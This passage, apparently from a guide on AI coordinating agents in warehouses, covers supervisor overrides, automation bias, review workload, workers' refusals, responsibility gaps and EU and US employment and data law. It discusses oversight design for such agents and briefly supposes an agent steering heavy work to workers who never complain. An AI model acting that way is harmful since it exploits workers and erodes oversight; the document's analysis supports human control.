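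The stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The researchers say the overrides helped there because the software has no sales history for new products, while buyers hear from suppliers which parts the dealerships are ordering. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline.

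In a warehouse, the first week with a new conveyor or an unfamiliar customer's cartons is similar to introducing a new product. Supervisors' overrides are probably most useful then, and less useful on ordinary days, when the data covers years of similar conditions. A site that measured only the average effect of overrides could abolish them in the situations where it needs them.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain suggests a better way to use what people know. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. The merchants intervened before the calculation, so the algorithm could still work out the consequences of their changes. The two trials covered different decisions, and this difference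 alone may not explain the opposite results.

A supervisor could use the same approach with a coordinating agent. If she records that a jammed dock door is out of use until six, the solver can replan everything that depends on it. If she only cancels one move to that door, the agent may suggest a similar move three minutes later. She still needs a way to cancel a move directly, since she won't always have time to find the right field.

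Overrides also vary in quality, and software can partly predict which ones will do harm. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices, and category managers can override it with a larger discount. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked the managers' overrides by how their predicted profit margin compared with the algorithm's. For 15 days, they blocked a random selection of overrides from the worse half. This cut revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. The profit increase may look so large because the starting profit was small. The managers, who didn't know about the experiment, had been applying the same discount in every country.

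In a second experiment, Zalando blocked overrides across its whole range, regardless of the prediction. For the affected products, revenue fell by 38% but profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so those managers had improved on the algorithm. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which is too short to measure the later cost of unsold clothes.

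A site could use a similar prediction to ask a supervisor to recheck a doubtful override. Blocking the override would be much riskier than at Zalando, because the prediction uses the same data as the plan, and those data may not include the fact that made her object.

In the Alibaba packing experiment, researchers used workers' deviations from instructions as information for redesigning the software. Van Mieghem and colleagues report that packers deviated for 5.8% of all packages. The much higher rates given earlier apply only to packages that the new software had picked out as likely to end up in a larger box. The researchers distinguish cases where the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't from cases where the worker can't or won't follow a complicated instruction exactly. More data would help in the first case, and a simpler instruction in the second. Enforcing the instructions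 would solve neither problem, and workers can't obey them when the items don't fit in the box.

### Why supervisors let errors through

A right to override does little if the supervisor doesn't notice the agent's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, either by following wrong advice or by overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on X-ray images accompanied by suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

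People may also give up correct objections because they feel less sure of themselves. *Believing you’re working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment on simple visual judgements. Participants' confidence was a better predictor of whether they would change their minds than their accuracy was. They were less confident when they believed their partner was a machine, even though the machine and human partners performed identically. A new supervisor who sees a precise-looking plan on a screen might drop a justified doubt in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this on a warehouse floor.

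Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that demand planners react more strongly to a poor forecast from AI than to one from traditional software. John Aloysius, quoted there, attributes this to higher expectations. The same research found that people adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves. So a high override rate may be a fair response to poor software, and it might fall without enforcement once the software improves.

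Supervisors also lose the skills they need to judge a plan. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, made this point about industrial process control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases but takes away the routine work that gave them practice. She added that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

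Some recent evidence of this loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The drills without the agent, recommended earlier as preparation for outages, would also give supervisors some of the practice they need to recognise a bad plan.

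### What effective oversight requires

Laws and company policies often address the risks of automated decisions by requiring a human overseer. Ben Green criticises this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable while shifting the blame to the overseer. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

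Green writes about governments, and the evidence is more mixed than his argument might suggest. Buyers at the car-parts retailer made good overrides for new products, and some of Zalando's managers beat the algorithm. But his demand for evidence applies well to employers too. An employer can easily write a policy saying that managers make the final decision, but whether they actually do depends on the conditions in the table.

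| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reason for a move, the age of the data, and the likely result of refusing | Ask her to explain three recent moves |
| Time | Enough minutes to look at what she approves | Multiply the number of moves by the time one check takes |
| Competence | Recent practice in running the area herself | Have her plan an hour by hand |
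| Power | An override that works at once | Time it from her decision to the new message on the scanner |
| No penalty | Ratings and bonuses that don't suffer from honest overrides | Compare the ratings of supervisors who override often and rarely |

By these standards, some of Amazon's arrangements were weak. A manager who has to ask an engineer in a chat channel to switch off enforcement doesn't have an effective override, even if the engineer agrees within minutes. Amazon also moved troubleshooting for AutoFlow from the warehouses to an office in Arizona, where staff can monitor data from several sites at once but probably can't see the jammed door. Supervisors on the floor have less time than they used to. Bloomberg Businessweek cites official US figures of about 10 workers per supervisor in logistics warehouses in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020.

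The penalty is the easiest condition to overlook. If a company treats fewer overrides as a success, a supervisor will soon learn that each one counts against her. But if she follows a bad plan and misses the truck, she may be in trouble for that too. Drecksler notes that it is difficult to ask managers to trust the software's decisions while they remain accountable for them. The employer should either let her change the plan or stop holding her responsible for its results.

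Managers can also abuse overrides. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, reports that managers distrusted the recommendations particularly when following them might leave their own area with too few people. A manager who keeps four spare packers protects her own figures but leaves the next area short. A floor-wide manager can address this by reviewing overrides that repeatedly keep people in one place. Judging area managers partly on the whole building's results would also weaken their motive for keeping spare workers.

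The employer should make an official override easier than a workaround. Someone who edits a time record to keep a worker overrules the agent, but also puts a false entry into the data the agent will use to plan next week. One tap to override and another to choose a reason, such as wrong data, unsafe, person unavailable or other, would take a few seconds. Longer explanations can wait until after the shift.

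### How many decisions a person can check

Time is the one condition that an employer can calculate before buying anything. A system that recalculates every three minutes runs 160 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If each cycle produces five moves and the supervisor spends 20 seconds checking each one, the total is

160 × 5 × 20 seconds = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Five moves and 20 seconds are assumptions, because the accounts of Amazon's pilot don't give these figures. Twenty seconds is a short time for the supervisor to read the move, look at both areas and remember whether the worker has a limitation. With 800 moves per shift, a new one arrives every 36 seconds on average. If the agent sends each move after three minutes unless she vetoes it, about five will be waiting at any time. At 20 seconds per move, she would spend more than half the shift looking at a screen instead of watching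 the crew, and she is the person who notices when somebody is in pain.

She will most likely approve everything without reading it. The site would then be fully automated in practice, even though it formally requires human approval.

The table compares some alternatives. It assumes that a flagged or sampled move gets a full minute instead of 20 seconds.

| Arrangement | Moves checked | Time per shift | Main weakness |
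|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, three-minute cycles | 800 | 4.4 hours | Approval turns into a habit |
| Every move, 15-minute cycles | 160 | 53 minutes | Slower response to real problems |
| Exceptions only, one move in ten | 80 | 80 minutes | Misses errors that no rule flags |
| Random sample of one in twenty, after the shift | 40 | 40 minutes | Too late for the worker concerned |
| Cap of two moves per worker, crew of forty | At most 80 | 27 minutes at 20 seconds each | Rules out some useful moves |

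Slower cycles save time only if the number of moves per cycle stays about the same. If the agent makes ten moves every 15 minutes, checking takes 1.8 hours. AutoFlow also shows that a 15-minute cycle doesn't by itself prevent overreaction.

In review by exception, the supervisor sees only moves that meet certain criteria. A program outside the language model should apply the criteria, because an agent that misreads a situation won't flag it for review. Useful criteria include a worker's second move in an hour, a move shortly before a break, and a move based on data more than ten minutes old or on a task time that the language model estimated itself. The criteria have to be narrow, because a supervisor who gets eighty warnings a shift, nearly all of them about harmless moves, will learn to dismiss them.

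Sampling can find errors that no rule covers. Suppose one move in fifty is bad, and the reviewer recognises a bad move when she sees one. If she reviews 40 random moves per shift, she has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one bad move in a given shift, and about a 98% chance over five shifts. Sampling can therefore find a recurring fault within a week, but too late to help workers whom the agent has already sent to the wrong place.

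A cap reduces the number of moves, which is the real problem. In a crew of forty, 800 moves would have each person changing station twenty times per shift, or once every 24 minutes. Few crews would put up with that, even if someone checked each move carefully. The waiting rule for short lulls would remove many of these moves anyway. A sensible arrangement is to cap the moves first, then let the supervisor veto any that remain and draw her attention to the exceptions. If one in ten of the 80 moves is an exception and she also reviews ten random ones afterwards, the detailed checks take 18 minutes.

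The site can test whether a supervisor is still paying attention by occasionally planting a bad instruction for her to review, such as one sending a worker without a licence to a forklift. The rule checker would block the instruction if she approved it, so no worker would be at risk. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. If the supervisor misses several planted errors, the employer should first suspect that she has too much to check.

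### Workers who question or refuse an instruction

A worker often knows about a danger before the supervisor does, because he is standing next to it. He should be able to ask why he got an instruction, report that he can't carry it out, or refuse it as unsafe. If he asks why he should move, the agent can answer automatically, for example that the ten o'clock truck is forty cartons behind. If he reports that he can't do a task, the agent should release him from it and notify the supervisor, without asking him for a diagnosis. If he refuses a task as unsafe, the task itself should stop.

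When a worker refuses an unsafe task, stopping only that worker would be dangerous. Suppose Ben refuses to pull a pallet from a damaged rack. If the agent only marks Ben as unavailable, its solver will assign the pallet to the next available person, who may be new and less willing to object. The refusal should therefore block the task and its location for everyone until a person has checked the rack, and only that person should be able to lift the block.

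The law protects some refusals but sets a high threshold. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work protects workers who leave their station because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) says workers have a right to refuse when they genuinely and reasonably fear death or serious injury, have where possible asked the employer to remove the danger, and have no time to get an inspection. A damaged rack might meet these tests. A sore shoulder or a pace that causes injury over several months probably wouldn't, so the employer needs its own, more generous rule.

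A good rule would let a worker stop a task on an honest suspicion, with full pay while he waits, and would not count the time as idle. The employer should also keep refusals out of the data that the agent uses to choose between workers, apart from limits that a worker has declared. Alibaba's software reduced deviations by predicting them, which was harmless when the issue was box size. But an agent that predicted who refuses heavy work could give it to the people who never complain, and its record would show fewer and fewer refusals. The limits on heavy lifts per person would prevent only the worst of this.

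Workers need to be able to reach a person without going through the agent. During the pandemic, an Amazon system that handled personal leave jammed and sent large numbers of notices accusing workers of abandoning their jobs, according to an account published by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Human-resources staff then rushed to save those workers' jobs. The leave system was an older administrative system, but a worker who gets a wrong message from an agent also needs someone with the authority to correct it.

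On a shift, this could be the person who takes over the area in an outage, and workers should be able to reach that person by voice within, say, two minutes for safety questions. The night shift needs the same cover as the day shift. The channel should work when the agent is down and support languages the workers speak well. Workers' messages shouldn't go to the agent automatically, since some will be complaints about it. Each area could also have a stop command like the one in the Cairo trial.

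### Whether people obey machines

People given a refusal button won't necessarily use it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, and then smoke set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. Emergencies leave little time to think, but workers face some of the same pressure on a busy evening before a truck departs.

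People may be more willing to defy a machine when the task is merely tedious. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier and colleagues, 2013), either a person or a robot told participants to keep renaming computer files and urged them on when they protested. Of those instructed by the person, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% of those instructed by the robot. The experiment had only 27 participants, and nearly half of those with the robot still obeyed it, even though it was the size of a toy and the task was pointless.

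Neither experiment put anybody's wages at risk. An employee who gets an instruction on a scanner knows it has the employer's authority, so he has more reason to comply than a volunteer who can walk out. Warehouse workers also resist in less open ways. Cheon and Erickson's study of Amazon's fulfilment centres has "work games" in its title, a term sociologists have long used for the ways workers play with or around the rules of a monotonous job to keep some control over it. A picker who dislikes an instruction might scan an item early or take a slow route instead of pressing a button that records his name in a log.

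Even if no worker refuses an instruction in the first month, some of the instructions may have been unreasonable. The supervisor can ask a few workers each week which instruction they would have refused, and why they didn't. Training should include deliberately bad instructions, so that everybody has practiced refusing the agent before they need to on the job. How supervisors treat the first real refusal will probably affect the crew more than the training does. Other workers are more likely to speak up if the one who refused gets thanks and a quick answer than if he has to explain a gap in his scans the next morning.

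## Settling who answers for a scheduling decision

Suppose Cho's personnel file contains a medical restriction on heavy lifting, but nobody has connected the file to the rule checker. At 17:42 the agent proposes sending her to unload a trailer by hand. The supervisor approves the move four seconds later, and Cho injures her back within half an hour. Somebody will ask who is "responsible", which can mean at least four things.

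Responsibility can mean causing the harm. The missing connection, the agent's proposal, the supervisor's approval and a heavy carton all helped cause the injury. The agent is a cause in the way a faulty brake is. It can also mean being answerable, or having to explain what happened and put it right. A site manager is answerable for an accident on her day off, even if she did nothing wrong. An agent can write something that reads like an explanation, but it can't owe anyone an explanation or compensate Cho.

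To be blameworthy, a person must also have done something wrong, with a fair chance of avoiding it, and must have known about the danger or had good reason to know. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or a fine, and it often falls on somebody who deserves no blame. In many countries, employer-paid insurance covers injuries at work regardless of fault, so Cho may receive her money while people are still arguing about blame.

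### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator can do this.
3. With a machine that learns and acts by itself, neither of them can, even in principle.
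4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, morally or legally, for what such a machine does.
5. Giving up these machines is not a realistic option.
6. So there will be harms that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover.

The claim about prediction fits coordinating agents fairly well, although the language model inside one usually stays the same between versions. Nobody can predict how the model will interpret an oddly worded maintenance note, and identical runs of the same agent can produce very different results. But Cho's injury was easy to foresee, because an agent whose rule checker has no access to medical restrictions will sooner or later send a restricted worker to a heavy job.

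This points to a weakness in the first step, because people are often responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail. A dog owner who leaves the gate open doesn't know whom the dog will bite, but knows what kind of harm can happen. A defender of Matthias can answer that this makes the owner responsible for taking a risk, which is different from being responsible for the bite, and that no careful person would expect some kinds of harm. That seems right, but freak accidents happened in warehouses before software did any of the scheduling, and probably only a small share of an agent's errors are equally surprising.

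Sven Nyholm offers another reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argues that machines such as self-driving cars pursue goals that people have given them, under people's supervision, so responsibility belongs to the people who set the goals, watch the machines and can step in. This argument applies well to an employer who chose the agent's goal, but less well to the floor supervisor, because a coordinating agent takes over part of the supervision and she sees only a fraction of what it does.

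Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap does not exist, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice and blame is only one of its forms. Even if nobody deserves blame for Cho's injury, she can demand an explanation and a repair from her employer. Lawmakers can also close the financial part of the gap by making somebody pay without proof of fault. Neither remedy makes anyone deserve blame, and an employer who treats compensation as an ordinary cost may change nothing, which is a reason to require repairs to the system as well as payment.

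For an employer, the claim most worth disputing is that giving up the machines is unrealistic. That may be true for a whole society, but a single site can limit how it uses them. It can let an agent order tasks but not discipline workers, or refuse to start using the agent until the rule checker has the medical restrictions. An employer who ignored those options can't complain that the agent was unpredictable.

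### The nearest human takes the blame

The gap argument concerns harm with nobody to blame. In practice, people may blame somebody who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame, which protects the technology. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

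An Observer column reproduced on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. Federal accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its lack of precautions against complacency. The person nearest to an accident may have done something wrong, but the inquiry should also examine the organisation's part in it.

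Cho's supervisor is in a similar position, because her name is next to the approval in the log. How much blame she deserves depends on facts that may not be in the log. If she had to check 800 moves in a shift and her screen didn't display the restriction, she had no fair chance to catch the error, and her employer could have foreseen that such quick approval would be weak oversight. If the screen showed a red warning about lifting and the agent had proposed only three moves all evening, most people would rightly blame her. In cases between these, she may deserve some blame for not saying that she had stopped reading the proposals, and her manager may deserve more if the approval times had been on a report for weeks.

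An employer can also create a crumple zone unintentionally by adding an approval button late in a project without the conditions for effective oversight described earlier.

### Dividing the roles before the first shift

Five parties usually have some influence on what a coordinating agent does: the employer, the floor supervisor, the system owner, the provider and the model developer. The system owner is a named manager who looks after the agent's settings, data connections and versions at the site. The provider supplies the system but often rents the language model inside it from the model developer, which trains it. The table suggests how to divide the work among the five, since no statute prescribes the full division. The last column shows who should pay in a sensible arrangement, though national law may change this.

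| Party | Goals and limits | Changes | Stopping | Answers and pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, through the site manager | Sets the goal, authority levels and hard limits, after hearing the safety officer and worker representatives | Approves every change to these | Can stop the agent across the site | Injuries, lost pay and unlawful instructions |
| System owner | Turns the goal and limits into settings | Approves new versions and data connections after replays | Can stop the agent across the site at any hour | Explains tests and known faults; pays nothing personally |
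| Floor supervisor | Sets priorities within the shift | Approves or vetoes moves in her area | Can stop the agent in her area | Gives an honest account of what she saw and did; pays nothing personally |
| Provider | States what the system is for and where it fails | Gives notice, and lets the employer delay an update | Can withdraw a dangerous version, with a warning to the site | Defects in the system |
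| Model developer | None at the site | Gives notice before changing or retiring a model | Can cut off access in an emergency | Accurate documentation, and defects in the model |

The employer comes first in the last column because a worker can't be expected to find out which of three firms made the mistake. Cho should be able to claim from the company that told her to unload the trailer, which can then try to recover the money from the provider. How much it recovers depends on the contract, and software contracts often cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. With annual fees of €60,000 and a claim of €200,000, such a cap would leave the employer bearing at least €140,000 even if the provider caused the whole loss. A buyer should therefore negotiate a separate, higher cap for personal injury, or insure the difference.

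Changes to a running agent need more care than its launch because they look small. A night manager who types that the ten o'clock truck must leave full "whatever it takes" changes the agent's goal, so the system should accept such a message only within limits set by the site manager. When a provider swaps in a newer language model overnight, it changes how the agent reads every note, so the employer should be able to stay on the old version until the replays are finished.

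Many people should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. A supervisor who sees something odd shouldn't need to find the system owner before stopping it. The agent can also stop because the provider or the model developer shuts it off or has a server failure, so the contract should require them to give warning where possible.

Under this division, an investigator would first ask Cho's employer why it launched the agent without access to medical restrictions. If the system owner had reported the missing connection and the site manager launched the agent anyway, the site manager would have the most to explain. If the provider had advertised that the product respects medical restrictions "out of the box", the employer would have a claim against the provider. The model developer would probably not be involved.

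### When the EU's AI Act covers a crew schedule

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems meant for decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal. It also covers systems that monitor and evaluate people at work, and systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". According to Recital 57, these systems are classed as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights.

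Whether the rule on tasks applies therefore depends on what the agent uses to choose between people. The rule covers an agent that sends Ana to the trailer because she unloads fastest, since this allocates the task by her behaviour, but it may well not cover one that sends the next free picker to the longest queue using only volumes and truck times. Licences and declared limits are harder to classify. A lifting restriction is plausibly a personal characteristic, so using the data that would have protected Cho could also make the system high-risk.

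An employer that removed those data to avoid the Act would be acting perversely, and the move might not work. The agent could still be high-risk because it evaluates how quickly people respond, or because it decides who goes home early, if a court regards that as a decision on the terms of the working relationship. For most agents that manage a named crew, it is safer to assume that the rules apply.

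A provider can claim an exemption if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, but never if the system profiles people. In an example from the European Commission, caseworkers at an employment agency use software that evaluates jobseekers, and they may rely on it heavily. The software can't qualify for the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. The example is about recruitment, but the same reasoning suggests that an approval button wouldn't exempt an agent that recommends who should unload the trailer. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, has a section on preventing circumvention of the exemption.

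For a high-risk system, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, here the employer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement matters for Cho's supervisor, who had formal authority but no time. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, ensure that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend the system if there is reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

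Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Cho could probably demand one for the trailer, but a picker who had to walk to aisle 9 probably couldn't.

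An employer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties in addition to its own, if it builds a coordinating agent on a general-purpose model, for example from NVIDIA's blueprint, and puts it into service under its own name. The same happens if it uses an ordinary office assistant to allocate tasks by individual performance.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Although the right to an explanation is in a different chapter, it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before then. A system already on the market by that date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. An employer who buys a system in 2026 should write the same oversight and information duties into the contract,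 because the Act may not impose them on that system for years.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to coordinating agents. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

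Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the involvement is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A four-second approval would be hard to defend on that test.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay a loan, and a bank used the figure to refuse somebody credit. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a score and the bank decided. By analogy, a provider's ranking of unreliable workers could be an automated decision if managers nearly always act on it. In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet,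 the court held that the person is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

The rulings closest to task allocation are from April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It said that staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found no proof that their role was more than symbolic. The court also treated the automatic allocation of rides as a decision with significant effects on drivers, and ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind several automated decisions. The companies could not refuse to explain them just by making a general appeal to trade secrets.

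These rulings apply only partly to warehouses. A driver who gets worse rides earns less that day, but a picker paid by the hour earns the same in any aisle. A single move between stations is therefore unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Sending a worker home without pay, repeatedly denying the same worker overtime, or giving one worker the heavy work every evening could well be.

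### Amazon's fine in France

The GDPR limits the data behind scheduling decisions even when no single decision is significant. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over how it monitored warehouse workers through their scanners. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL accepts that the business can justify using scanners to run its warehouses, but objects to three indicators. One flagged any item that a worker stowed less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another flagged pauses of ten minutes or more, and the third flagged pauses of between one and ten minutes. CNIL thought workers might have to justify every interruption.

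According to SecurityWeek, Amazon replied that it recorded idle time to find supply chain problems quickly. It appealed, but said it would switch off the speed warning and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The court saw the speed warning as a way to find stowing errors rather than to make people work faster. It found the idle-time indicator proportionate because that indicator ignored shorter pauses and didn't govern legal breaks. It treated the indicator for shorter pauses as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. CNIL described that indicator more broadly, which may explain some of the disagreement.

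The court upheld the finding that Amazon kept too much data for too long. Amazon had stored every quality and productivity indicator for 31 days and couldn't show why it needed each one for that long to reassign workers, coach them, plan work or evaluate performance. The court called this serious negligence. Amazon hadn't contested other breaches, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly about how it used their data.

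According to CNIL, a supervisor who wants to reassign people during a peak can rely on live data and selected aggregate figures, such as weekly ones, without every detail of the past month. CNIL considered weekly statistics for each employee sufficient for planning and evaluation. The same limits should apply to what an agent stores. If the agent keeps every scan by every worker because the data might improve a future plan, the employer will have trouble showing that each item is necessary. The ruling doesn't set a permitted number of days, so a site that keeps detailed records for a fortnight still has to justify them.

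Forecasts based on crew averages, recommended earlier for fairness, would also be easier to defend than forecasts for individual workers. The employer should record the purpose and deletion date of each type of data before the agent starts, and give temporary workers the privacy notice before their first scan.

### Delivery platforms, defective software and pending proposals

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets stricter rules for digital labour platforms, which organise paid work through an app or website at customers' request. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers many delivery companies, including their employed couriers, but not an ordinary warehouse that uses an agent to direct its own staff.

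Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the working relationship. Platforms must disclose which automated systems they use and the main factors behind those systems' decisions. If a decision made or supported by such a system significantly affects workers, they can ask for an explanation and have a person review it. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect people, and must involve worker representatives in the evaluation. They must not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

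The people who oversee the system must also have the power to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A warehouse supervisor who worries that each override counts against her has no equally direct protection, but her employer could provide it by copying the clause into its own rules.

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people injured by defective software to claim compensation from the company that produced it. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can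 also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The manufacturer stays liable for later updates under its control and can't exclude this liability by contract.

Cho could use these rules against a provider whose product was supposed to check medical restrictions and didn't. She would have a weaker case if her employer had never connected the file. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property. It doesn't cover a day's pay lost because the agent wrongly sent a worker home, so that claim is still against the employer. National rules on accidents at work may also affect which claims Cho can bring.

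The Commission has not yet proposed a separate directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The European Parliament asked it to do so in December 2025, with provisions on information, consultation and human oversight of important decisions. The Commission has consulted unions and employers on the subject while preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which it plans to propose in late 2026. Negotiation and national legislation would take time even if agreement came quickly, so employers are unlikely to face new duties soon.

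The 1989 framework directive on safety and health already requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, which is the most important point for an injury like Cho's. Hiring an outside service doesn't remove that duty, and neither do the workers' own safety obligations. An employer therefore can't avoid it by blaming the provider or the supervisor who pressed the button.

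### The employer's safety duty and quota laws in the United States

No US federal statute specifically covers software that assigns tasks. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. This applies whether a supervisor or a program assigned the dangerous task. But the clause is hard to apply to the pace of work, because there is no federal ergonomics standard, and the authorities must prove that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. In December 2024 OSHA settled several ergonomics cases against Amazon, which agreed to company-wide ergonomic measures and a penalty of $145,000, a very small sum for a company of its size.

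Injured workers usually receive workers' compensation without proving fault, and in exchange they generally can't sue their employer for negligence. They may still be able to sue the provider, though American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Providers can also face discrimination claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed such claims to proceed in 2024 on the theory that a provider of hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. That case concerns job applications, but a provider whose AI agent assigns better-paid shifts might face the same argument.

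California has regulated the pace of warehouse work since 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In California, large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and of what may happen if they miss it. A worker doesn't have to meet a quota that prevents meal breaks, rest breaks, use of the toilet or compliance with safety law. Workers can also ask for their own speed data for the past 90 days.

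A coordinating agent could break this law without anybody noticing. If it sends a packer a list with a 20-minute target, and missing such targets can lead to a warning, the target is a quota and needs a written description. An agent that recalculates targets every few minutes makes it nearly impossible to keep that description accurate. In a similar dispute, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million in June 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas and evaluates people against their peers. An employer can avoid the problem by not using the agent's time estimates for discipline, or by fixing the targets in writing.

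### California's law on firing by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the definition of such a system is broad enough to include productivity scores and attendance analysis if they feed into these decisions, so it applies whether or not the system uses a language model.

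If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human has to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the worker a separate written notice that it primarily relied on such a system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must include a contact who can answer questions, and the worker can ask for a description of their own data. The statute doesn't define "primarily", which will probably lead to lawsuits. But once somebody shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it complied with the statute.

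The human check can fail because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If the agent flags the worker who was freeing a jammed pallet, a reviewer who looks only at the scans will find the gap and confirm the result. Asking the worker and the supervisor would reveal the mistake, and a careful employer will require reviewers to do so in every case. If the law had already applied, the people who reviewed the agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker at Andon Market would have had to meet its requirements.

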